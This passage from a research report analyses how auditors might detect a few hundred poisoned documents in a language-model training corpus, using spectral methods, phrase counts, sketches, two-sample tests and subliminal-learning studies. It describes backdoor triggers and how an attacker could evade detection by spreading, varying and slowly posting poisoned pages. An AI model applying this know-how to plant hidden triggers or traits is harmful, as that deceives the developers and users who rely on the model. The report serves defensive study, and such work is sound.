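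However, the theorem requires about d²/ε³ examples. If the poisoned share ε is constant, an auditor can meet this requirement by collecting more data. But when the number of poisoned documents k is constant, ε = k/n and the requirement grows as n³, so each added document makes it harder to meet. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a corpus of 260 million documents with d = 1,000 would need about 40 million poisoned ones, or 16% of the corpus. Like the earlier lemma, this is a sufficient condition, and the experiments succeeded with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. Still, it suggests that detection is limited more by the number of poisoned examples to average over than by their distance from the clean ones.

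### Raising the share by grouping

All the successful image experiments relied on labels to raise the share of poison. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the whole training set but almost 5% of the images with the target label. An auditor could try to do the same with a text corpus by dividing it by source, topic or writing style. The next table gives the distances for the running example if all 250 poisoned documents fall into one group and d = 1,000.

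| Documents in the group | Share poisoned | Distance that guarantees separation | Distance at which the leading direction becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million (no division) | 1 in 1.04 million | 2,500σ | 45σ |
| 2.6 million | 1 in 10,400 | 250σ | 14σ |
| 26,000 | about 1% | 25σ | 4.5σ |
| 5,000 | 5% | 11σ | 3.0σ |

If the corpus is split into the right groups, one poisoned document in a million is no harder to find than the poison in CIFAR-10. A narrow group may also have less natural structure than the whole corpus, which would make the poison even easier to find.

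A random division gives none of this benefit. If the auditor splits the corpus into 52,000 random groups of 5,000 documents, nearly every poisoned document is the only one in its group. The distance needed to detect it is then about 47σ, slightly more than without any division. A division that partly matches the poison requires a distance between these extremes. For example, if the poisoned documents are spread across 50 groups, with five in each, the required distance is about 21σ.

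Grouping web pages by topic, a natural choice, would probably separate the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with text from a different ordinary document, so a tool that sorts by topic could spread the 250 pages across many groups. Grouping by web domain would work if the attacker put every page on one site, but not if they used hundreds of comment sections. The ideal group is all the pages that contain the trigger, but an auditor who could form it would already have found the poison.

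Even when the right group exists, the auditor has to find it among thousands of others. Applying the removal step to every group of 5,000 documents would delete 375 from each, or 19.5 million in all. Applying it only to the most suspicious group avoids that loss, but in a web corpus that group could easily be spam or badly converted tables.

Searching for the right group works when there are few candidates. Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE on each of the ten classes and chose the one with the highest average score, which was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Wang, Hayase and colleagues ran a similar search on handwritten digits, with 30% of the data sources malicious. The search always found the target class when they could rule out at least one of the ten classes in advance, but it was less reliable when they could not. Neither result is strong evidence about how well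 a search through 52,000 groups of web pages would work.

Grouping can also fail if the auditor keeps only an average for each group. Wang, Hayase and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their raw data. They used SPECTRE to exclude malicious participants from the training of a second model, which checked predictions of the target class. With 15% of participants malicious and everyone's data alike, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when SPECTRE used one average per participant. When participants' data differed naturally, as different people's handwriting does, the attack succeeded 57% of the time. Averaging only the examples with the target label reduced this to 3%, and using the individual examples reduced it to 1%. Differences between honest participants had hidden the poison in the overall averages. Differences between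 websites could similarly hide it in a table of averages by source.

### Tests on code models

The tests closest to language-model training use models that write summaries of code. The trigger is a harmless addition to the code, such as a line that never runs, and the poisoned model responds to it with a fixed, reassuring summary. The output is free text, so there are no labels to group examples by.

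Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 settings of spectral signatures against nine attacks, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. The usual settings performed poorly. For five of the nine attacks, some other setting left a weaker backdoor, and for one of those five it cut the attack success rate after retraining from 100% to 4%. For another attack, with 10% of the data poisoned, no setting brought the rate below 99%.

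The number of directions mattered most when poison was scarce. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 98% when Le and colleagues scored examples on one to three leading directions, and 11% when they used ten to fifty. Natural variation in the code took up the first few directions, so the poison was detectable only when lower-ranked ones were included. At a rate of one in a million, its signal would presumably rank much lower still, if it stood out from the noise at all. These settings also removed 10% or 15% of the training data. Removing the same proportion of the running example would delete at least 26 million documents to try to catch 250 poisoned ones.

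Le and colleagues also applied their improved settings to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, again at a 1% share. The attack success rate fell from 25% to 12.5% for one kind of trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but stayed at 100% for a simple fixed trigger. All these figures are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were very few test cases.

The share of poisoned examples caught only weakly predicted whether a backdoor survived. Across all settings, its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the purity of the remaining data. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, since a filter that catches 90% of a large number of poisoned examples can still leave enough to create the backdoor.

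Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested much lower poisoning shares in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* One dataset had 8 poisoned samples in 10,000, and the other had 20 in 300,000, or about one in 15,000. With the larger dataset, a fixed trigger still worked 83% of the time on one model. The spectral method caught none of the poisoned samples in either dataset, although earlier studies had found it more than 90% precise at a 1% share.

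The theory predicts this failure. The representations came from CodeBERT, which usually produces 768 numbers per sample. At that width, the leading direction becomes visible at about 19σ in the smaller dataset and 28σ in the larger. The test was also strict, because the method could flag only 12 samples in the smaller dataset and 30 in the larger. The reported attack success rates are for three other models, so CodeBERT may have learned the backdoors less well and separated the poison less clearly. Wang, Yang and colleagues add that the method took too long on 300,000 samples because its running time grows with the square of the number of samples. That is an implementation problem, since a program can compute the covariance matrix in one pass through the data.

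One in 15,000 is about 70 times the share in the running example. There appears to be no published test of spectral signatures on a language model with pretraining poison near one in a million, although the models of Souly and colleagues would be suitable for one. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as an example. The model's representation probably changes most just after the trigger, and averaging over a page of 1,000 tokens would dilute that change. Treating every token as a separate example would avoid the dilution but raise n from 260 million to 260 billion. If only one token per page carried the mark, the leading direction would then become visible at about 250σ.

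## How much detail must a summary keep to notice 250 documents?

A covariance matrix stays the same size however large the corpus is. A larger summary can store whole documents or count individual phrases, and 250 documents may then be detectable. The size needed depends on what the summary stores.

### Reading a random sample

An auditor who reads s documents, drawn at random from n, misses all k poisoned ones with a probability of about

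e^(−ks/n).

This equals one half when s is about 0.69n/k. In the running example, that is 720,000 documents, which would take one person six years to read full-time at one a minute.

A single poisoned page is easy to overlook. Finding the same string on two unrelated pages would be better evidence, but the sample must then contain two poisoned pages. For a 50% chance of that, an auditor has to sample about 1.75 million documents, and must remember the string from the first poisoned page until reaching the second.

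A language model could read the sample, but it would make mistakes. A sample of 720,000 documents has an even chance of containing any poison. If the model wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will raise about 720 false alarms in that sample. If it also recognises only one poisoned document in ten, the sample must be ten times as large to give an even chance of catching one.

If the number of poisoned documents is fixed at 250, a random sample must cover about 0.28% of the corpus to have an even chance of including at least one, so the sample must grow in proportion to the corpus. If the attacker instead controlled 0.1% of the documents, a random sample of about 700 would give the same chance at any corpus size.

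### Counting phrases

A list of phrase frequencies covers every document but records only how often each phrase occurs. If occurrences are independent, the count of a phrase expected to occur λ times typically varies by about √λ. The table compares this variation with 250 extra occurrences, one for each poisoned page. The last column is for an auditor who doesn't know λ and must estimate it from a clean corpus of the same size, whose count also varies by chance.

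| Expected count in clean text | Typical chance variation | 250 extra, in standard deviations, if the auditor knows the expected count | The same, if the auditor compares with a clean corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The extra occurrences from 250 poisoned documents are obvious for a phrase as rare as plum-kettle-88, but for a phrase that clean text contains 100,000 times, they are smaller than the ordinary chance variation in its count.

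The auditor doesn't know which phrase to check, so has to test them all. Suppose the table lists 100 billion different phrases, a plausible order of magnitude for runs of several tokens in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor has to ignore any excess below about 7.1 standard deviations, compared with 3 for a phrase chosen in advance.

The stricter standard is less of a burden than it sounds. If the auditor knows how often a phrase should occur, they can still notice 250 extra occurrences when the expected count is up to about 1,200, compared with about 7,000 under the looser standard. If they compare against a clean corpus of the same size instead, the limit is about 500. Triggers that this stricter search misses have a local contamination below about a third.

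### Comparing two frequency tables

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, developed a test for two tables that may differ in a few unknown categories. Their examples are deciding whether two texts have the same author and spotting the start of an outbreak in counts of symptoms. For a suspect corpus and a clean reference of the same size, it works as follows:

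1. For each phrase, take its count x in the reference and its count y in the suspect corpus.
2. If the two corpora come from the same source, each of the x + y occurrences is equally likely to fall in either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that x + y tosses would split at least as unevenly as x and y do.
3. Apply higher criticism to all the p-values.

A phrase that occurs 250 times in the suspect corpus and never in the reference corpus is like a coin landing heads 250 times in a row. Even in a search of 100 billion phrases, 41 heads in a row would be convincing evidence that the difference isn't due to chance.

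Donoho and Kipnis work out how large a difference must be for the test to detect it, which depends on how common the phrases are. When expected counts are far above the logarithm of the number of phrases, the detection boundary has the same shape as the one for bell-shaped scores, but the strength r has to be twice as large because the reference is noisy too. A much larger reference removes the need to double r.

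The boundary changes when expected counts are far below that logarithm, as they are for a made-up trigger. If the poison alters the count of only one phrase out of V, Donoho and Kipnis's formula reduces to log₂V extra occurrences. That is about 37 for 100 billion phrases, and doubling V adds one more. They suspect that another test would do better for extremely rare phrases, but 250 repetitions of a string are far above the boundary anyway.

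As with document scores, higher criticism is unnecessary against such an attacker. Donoho and Kipnis prove that when few enough phrases are altered, looking only at the smallest p-value has the same detection boundary as higher criticism. In a table of 100 billion phrases, this holds for up to about 560 altered phrases if they are common, and up to about seven if they are rare.

Phrase tables also have an advantage over tests on document scores because each p-value belongs to a specific phrase. An auditor who detects the poisoning from the smallest p-value also learns the trigger, plum-kettle-88.

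### Where a clean reference comes from

All of this depends on the reference corpus, starting with its size. If the two corpora differ in size, Donoho and Kipnis replace the fair coin with one biased in proportion to the sizes. When the reference is ten times as large as the suspect corpus, 12 occurrences of a phrase absent from the reference are enough to pass the standard for 100 billion phrases. When the reference is a tenth as large, about 300 are needed, so the 250 poisoned pages are too few.

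The reference must also be free of the poison. If the attacker's pages were already online when the developer collected it, plum-kettle-88 will have similar counts in both tables and the test won't detect it. An older crawl is less likely to contain the poison, but it will also lack every product, politician and meme that has become known since.

Harmless repetition is probably the biggest problem. Suppose a new online shop has 250 product pages, each with the same sentence about returns. That sentence occurs 250 times in the suspect corpus and never in the reference, so its p-value is the same as the trigger's. The test assumes that occurrences are independent, but the shop's template produces all 250 at once. Counting websites instead of pages would remove the shop's sentence from the list. But it would also remove the trigger of an attacker who used a single site, and it would leave every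 new slogan that many sites quote.

The test would therefore detect a difference between almost any two crawls. It rejects the hypothesis that both come from the same source, which is false for many innocent reasons. The test still narrows the search from 260 million documents to a list of new, repeated strings, though that list could contain millions of entries.

Some triggers are not fixed phrases. A trigger might be two ordinary words that appear anywhere on the same page. A page of 1,000 tokens with 400 different words contains about 80,000 pairs of words, so the corpus contains about 21 trillion. A pair needs only a handful more occurrences than a phrase to stand out, but counting pairs takes about 80 times as much work as counting phrases of one length. The same page contains more than 10 million combinations of three words. A phrase table can't detect a trigger based on the length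 of the input, because there is no phrase to count.

### Tables cut to the most common items

A complete phrase table is too large to serve as a summary. At 15 bytes per entry, 100 billion phrases take up 1.5 terabytes, while the corpus is about one terabyte of text. Analysts therefore often keep only the most common phrases.

A summary that lists only the million most common words discards the rows in which 250 extra occurrences are easiest to see. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which a word's count is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word makes up 5% of a 260-billion-word corpus, the millionth occurs about 13,000 times, and a word that occurs 250 times ranks around 52 millionth. The list would omit a trigger that occurs only 250 times and keep the common words, for which 250 more occurrences make no visible difference.

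### Compact counting sketches

A sketch is a small data structure that estimates counts without storing the whole table. Jayadev Misra and David Gries published one of the simplest in 1982. It has m counters, each assigned to one phrase, and processes the text in a single pass:

1. If the next phrase already has a counter, add one to it.
2. If it has none and some counter stands at zero, assign that counter to the phrase and set it to one.
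3. If all the counters are in use, subtract one from each and move on without recording the phrase.

For example, two counters might process the sequence plum, rose, plum, fern, plum, moss, plum. The counter for "plum" reaches 2, drops to 1 when "fern" arrives, and ends at 3, one less than the true count.

Each subtraction step cancels m + 1 occurrences, one from each of the m counters plus the new one. A text with N occurrences can therefore contain at most N/(m + 1) such steps, and no phrase's count can fall short by more than that. Any phrase that occurs more than N/(m + 1) times still has a counter at the end. To guarantee a counter for a phrase that occurs k times, the sketch needs about N/k counters.

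In the running example, N is about 260 billion for phrases of one fixed length. Dividing by 250 gives 1.04 billion counters. If each counter takes 15 bytes, enough for a five-token phrase and its count, the sketch occupies about 16 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the corpus. That is large for a summary, but one server can hold it in memory.

No other method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose a corpus consists of N/k different phrases, each repeated k times. If two such corpora with different phrases had the same summary, some phrase would occur k times in one and never in the other. Looking that phrase up would give the same answer for both, so the answer would be wrong for one of them. A summary that is always right must therefore differ for every possible set of phrases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, and telling all the sets apart takes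 at least 57 billion bits, or about 7 gigabytes. Summaries that are allowed occasional errors can be smaller, but their worst-case size still grows in proportion to N/k. Real text is easier because a few very common phrases make up much of it.

Sparse poisoning is hard to detect with a small summary because the number of counters needed grows with N/k. If the attacker controlled 0.1% of the documents, k would be 260,000 here and would grow with the corpus, so a million counters would be enough for a corpus of any size. With k fixed at 250, the number of counters must grow in proportion to the corpus. Sampling the documents first does not help, because a 10% sample reduces N and k equally. It would also leave only about 25 occurrences of the trigger, which is fewer than the 41 needed when the reference and suspect corpus are the same size, but more than the 12 needed when the reference is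 ten times as large as the sample.

A sketch finds frequent phrases but doesn't show which ones are suspicious. As many as a billion different phrases could occur 250 times or more, so the auditor needs a reference to tell which are unexpected.

The task is far easier if the suspect corpus is an altered copy of one that the auditor has already sketched. With some types of sketch, the auditor can subtract the old sketch from the new one, which cancels out the text common to both. Only the poison's 250,000 tokens remain, so N/k is about 1,000 and a sketch with fewer than 100,000 counters is enough. This would expose tampering with a stored dataset, but not poison that was already on the web when the developer first collected the data.

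### Summaries with added noise

Publishers sometimes add random noise to a summary so that nobody can learn from it whether the data include a particular record. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee of this kind. A randomised summary M is ε′-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε′) · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

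The privacy parameter ε′ is unrelated to the contamination share ε. The smaller ε′ is, the less any one record can affect the summary.

If k poisoned documents are added to a clean corpus one at a time, each addition multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^(ε′), so all k multiply it by at most e^(kε′). The outputs that make an auditor raise the alarm are one such set, so an auditor with a false alarm rate of α detects the poison with probability at most e^(kε′)α.

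| Privacy parameter ε′ | Largest factor for 250 documents | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.28 | 6.4% |
| 0.004 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 12 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | no useful limit |
| 1 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | no useful limit |

The guarantee is strong enough to hide 250 documents when ε′ is well below 1/250, or 0.004. Above about 0.012, the bound exceeds 100% and provides practically no guarantee. Real releases often use values around 1 or higher, which protect single records but not groups of 250.

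Even without a guarantee that the poison stays hidden, it may not be visible. Suppose the publisher releases only the number of pages that contain plum-kettle-88, with Laplace noise added, which is the textbook method. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε′. At ε′ = 1, a count of 250 stands out, but at ε′ = 0.001 the standard deviation is about 1,400, and the noise hides it.

With the same method, a full phrase table needs 1,000 times as much noise in each count, because a page of 1,000 tokens contributes to about 1,000 counts. At ε′ = 1 the noise is again about 1,400, too large for the trigger's count of 250 to stand out. Limiting each page to ten randomly chosen phrases would not help. It would reduce the noise to 14, but the trigger would be among the chosen phrases on only two or three of the 250 pages, so the ratio of signal to noise would stay the same.

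What counts as a record matters too. If the publisher protects whole websites instead of pages, and the attacker has put all 250 pages on one site, the poison is a single record. At ε′ = 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can then detect it at most 14% of the time. (Applied to training instead of to a summary, the same guarantee limits how much the poison can change the model.)

### What published documentation contains

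Published descriptions of training data are far less detailed than phrase tables or sketches. Voluntary datasheets include a question about errors, noise and redundancies, where a creator who had noticed a strange repeated string could mention it. But the format doesn't require anyone to count phrases.

Voluntary documentation is also often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard short description of a model.

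Like the EU, California requires summaries of training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), California's AB 2013 calls for high-level descriptions, and policymakers want these to be as easy to digest as nutrition labels. A nutrition label lists a food's typical contents and isn't expected to reveal a contaminated batch.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers of general-purpose models must complete. Its requirements are precise enough to compare with the running example.

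| Subject | Detail that the form requires | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The corpus is in the middle band and would stay there if it were 38 times as large |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest | If all the text came from public datasets, one with 7.8 million documents could go unnamed |
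| Websites that the provider crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; for smaller firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower | The list might include an attacker's site, but without page counts |
| Licensed data | Whether agreements exist, and the type of content | No trace of individual documents |
| Filtering | A general description of measures against illegal content | No question about poisoning |

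Providers don't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works on the form, but they may add web addresses and more domains.

The domain list is the most detailed item, and it could include the attacker's site if one site hosted all 250 poisoned pages. Suppose the 260 million documents came from 10 million domains, an average of 26 pages each. A site with 250 pages could easily rank in the top 10%, and so appear on a list of the million largest domains. Someone who already suspected the site could look it up, but nothing on the list would distinguish it from the other names. If the attacker had instead used the comment sections of hundreds of large sites, the list would be the same with or without the poison.

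The notice lists five aims for the form, none related to poisoning: to help copyright holders enforce their rights, to support data protection, to let companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, to assist researchers, and to make markets more open and competitive. For these purposes, it matters which large sources a provider used. The law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and the notice is meant to balance openness against trade secrets. The European Commission calls the result a "common minimal baseline".

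Completed summaries are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text in the top size band, over 10 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 pages would be at most one part in 40 million of that text. The only public dataset the summary names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The form asks for a list of domains, but OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

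AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the providers examined named the specific websites they crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. The size bands add little information. Maynard, who collects these summaries, found six of 11 models in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included both GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters.

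Stricter enforcement may improve this, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a model's training data included specific content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

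Better compliance with the form would not help detect poisoning. Blankvoort and colleagues scored five early summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether the answers were clear and complete. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, received 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Those scores measure how well the summary serves people with legal rights in the data, and 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would not have changed them.

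A completed form contains perhaps 20 kilobytes of text, apart from any attached list of domains. In the worst case, a summary that reliably reports every phrase repeated 250 times needs at least about 7 gigabytes, several hundred thousand times as much. Publishing such a summary would also reveal much of what the Commission allows providers to keep secret, so it is more realistic for a developer or an auditor with confidential access to compute one.

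## When does a summary see more than a reader of single documents?

In diffuse poisoning, each altered document looks harmless, and the evidence exists only in the dataset as a whole. Sparse poisoning puts something odd in each poisoned page, which a reader could pick out if they knew what to look for.

Suppose an attacker has slightly changed the wording of 5,000 answers in a dataset, and an auditor has 5,000 unaltered answers to similar questions. The auditor trains a classifier on other answers of both kinds, and it labels 52% of each group correctly. This is too inaccurate to identify which answers were altered. Deleting everything it flags would remove 2,600 altered answers and 2,400 clean ones, reducing the altered share only from 50% to 48%. But the results across all 10,000 answers are enough to detect that the wording was changed. Guessing would label about 5,000 correctly, with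 a standard error of 50, while the classifier labels 5,200 correctly. A result at least four standard errors above the expected number would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tries.

Researchers already pool weak evidence in this way. Tests for whether a particular text was in a model's training data often do little better than chance, so *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines several of them over a whole set of texts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimated how much of the text in peer reviews came from a language model, without classifying any single review. It measured word use in human reviews (P) and in machine-written ones (Q), then found the share α for which (1 − α)P + αQ best fitted the reviews under study. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports the estimate as between 6.5% and 16.9%. The method uses Huber's mixture with Q known,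 but an auditor looking for unknown poison doesn't know Q.

### Comparing a corpus with a clean reference

An auditor who doesn't know Q can still test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, do this with a classifier:

1. Label the reference documents 0 and the suspect documents 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
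3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the documents set aside.
5. Compare the result with 50%. If the two sources are the same, accuracy varies around one half with a standard error of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of test documents.

By their formula, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a true accuracy of 52% about 99% of the time with 10,000 test documents, but only about 35% of the time with 1,000.

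Accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting sparse poison. In the running example, a perfect classifier would flag the 250 poisoned pages and call everything else clean. Even if every document were available for testing, the classifier's accuracy would exceed one half by only 0.02 standard errors. But the list of flagged pages would reveal the poison, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting the most confident predictions to see where two samples differ.

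Kernel mean comparisons test whether two samples differ without using a classifier. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two documents are. It implicitly describes each document by a list of features, which may be extremely long. The test statistic is the distance between the two samples' average feature lists, called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square equals the average similarity within the first sample, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. To see how large a value chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle documents between the samples and recalculate.

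Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this method to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were running the versions Meta had released. Their kernel counts the positions where two outputs have the same token. With an average of ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from Meta's versions.

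The evidence is mixed on which test is better. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier always distinguished research papers on different topics, while the strongest kernel test missed some differences. But in simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that tests based on classifier accuracy detected differences less often than direct statistical tests did. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so it ignores how far each document falls from the classifier's boundary.

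A kernel comparison is still a comparison of averages, so it has the same weakness against sparse poison as the average score.

### What makes a reference trustworthy

Like the comparison of phrase tables, both tests need a reference that is free of poison and otherwise similar to the suspect data. Some defences can fail when the reference contains even a little poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put one poisoned image into a reference set of 100, and the share of poisoned images that a leading detector caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. *SAGE* (2026) proposes using a small verified set that includes labelled poison, instead of assuming that a large set is clean.

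A two-sample test for diffuse poisoning should be less fragile, because its signal is proportional to the difference between the fractions of altered data in the two samples. If all of the suspect data and 1% of the reference data are altered, the test loses only 1% of its signal.

Differences unrelated to poisoning are harder to avoid. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes false alarms in which a test flagged unseen blog posts as a model's training data because the reference posts came from a slightly different distribution. Larger samples make this problem worse. If 10% of the documents in the running example were altered, the average score could reveal a shift as small as 0.002 standard deviations in each altered document. Two clean web crawls would rarely agree that closely, so at this scale mismatch between the corpus and the reference limits detection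 far more than chance does.

Data from before a known change can sometimes serve as a good reference for a summary. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares word frequencies with those in papers from before language models existed, and estimates that 89% of papers showed the models' influence by the end of 2025. This kind of comparison is harder to make for poisoning, which rarely has such a clear starting date.

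### Subliminal learning

The best evidence that harmless-looking data can carry a hidden trait comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait generates unrelated data, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models anyone can download. They told a teacher to love a particular animal or person, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted lists and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. They also trained a control student on numbers from a model without that instruction.

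When the researchers asked one student model about its favourite politician, it named Donald Trump about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But for three of the ten animals, training on that animal's numbers made students less likely to name it, and Ministral, one of the three models tested, hardly changed.

The numbers looked much the same with and without the trait. A simple classifier trained to separate lists by a panda-loving teacher from control lists had an AUC of 0.53, meaning it ranked a random panda list above a random control list 53% of the time. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are not meaningfully separable, which is true of single lists but doesn't follow for the dataset. With 1,000 test lists of each kind, an AUC of 0.53 would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance, and with 10,000 it would be about 7.

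In some models, a frequency table contains much of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from the resulting table, which removed any pattern in the order. Students of three small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but students of four OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on models trained as assistants, similar changes removed most of the effect, so a frequency table won't always be enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises another account, which traces the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

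Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between closely related models. They also proved that a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. Tang and colleagues have since found much weaker transfer between unrelated models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and read their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

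The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained adapters of certain sizes but not when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues, however, did see it in a small model with all parameters trained. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 98% of answers with the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) used in training, but in 1% with another prompt. Number lists are therefore an unreliable way to plant a trait, but ordinary prose can carry one too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports strong transfer through faithful paraphrases for two of five animal preferences.

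### Finding the trait in the whole dataset

Once a test has shown that a dataset is unusual, the auditor will want to know what a model would learn from it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes the whole dataset most probable under the teacher, the model that generated it. In 18 of 20 runs on sets of 10,000 number lists, the method wrote a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. It also found this trait in datasets from which student models had failed to learn it. The method needs no clean reference, but the auditor must have a suitable model.

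Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the success of one form of diffuse poisoning depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned documents, and that none of the data filters they tried stopped it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, could still often identify the topic of such a dataset from an average across its answers. They embedded each answer, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same question, averaged the differences, and looked for the closest words in a list of several hundred topics. When the clean model was a clean version of the teacher that produced the dataset, the 20 closest words included one related to the true topic for 97% of datasets, and one related to any given wrong topic for 7%. With other clean models, these figures were 57%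 and 11%.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a dataset's average internal representation to a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on that dataset, and watch how its answers change. For a dataset that favoured pandas, the method predicted that the model would name them 26% of the time, and the true figure after training was 30%. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data predicted no change. But for a dataset that favoured New York, the method predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, and the rate fell to 3%. The researchers also chose the intervention strength that gave the best result, which an auditor couldn't do before training.

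All three methods had an easy task, because every example in the tested datasets came from the biased source. If only a tenth of the examples came from it, the shift in the average would be a tenth as large.

An auditor with several datasets from one teacher can pool those too. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model on each dataset and look for the change that is most consistent across the resulting models. A hidden trait should recur in every dataset, even though the skills vary with the task. The method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, but it requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

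### Sparse poison that is bunched together

Sparse poison can also be easier to see in a group of documents than in single ones. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives the example of several $75 charges at the same shop on one credit card, which suggest fraud together but not individually. A few hundred poisoned pages may similarly share a website, a date or most of their text.

Suppose all 250 pages are on one site, and the auditor has the average score of each of 10 million sites. If sites differ only by chance, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations per page is enough to make this site stand out from all the others. Detecting the same pages from the corpus-wide average would require a shift of 190 standard deviations. But sites have their own styles, and if their true averages vary by half a standard deviation, the necessary shift in the site's average rises to about 2.9.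 *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020) compares whole distributions instead of averages, using a kernel to look for groups unlike the rest. This works only if most groups are normal, because the other groups serve as the reference.

Dates can help in the same way. If the corpus covers ten years evenly, about 71,000 pages date from each day, with a standard deviation of 267 from chance alone, so 250 extra pages on one day would not be noticeable. But if the auditor also divides the pages into 100 equally common topics, each topic has only about 710 pages a day, with a standard deviation of 27. An extra 250 gardening pages would then be 9.4 standard deviations above normal, well over the threshold of about 5.1 needed to search all 365,000 combinations of day and topic. Real uploads come in bursts, so daily counts vary more than chance alone would predict. If the standard deviation were three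 times as large, the excess would be only 3.1 standard deviations, which is below the threshold.

A count of near-duplicates would reveal pages made from one template, but it would also flag many ordinary online shops. Near-identical pages that appear on hundreds of unrelated sites in the same week are much more suspicious than any one of these signs alone. An attacker can avoid all of these signs by varying the text and posting slowly in many places.

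### What each kind of poisoning costs

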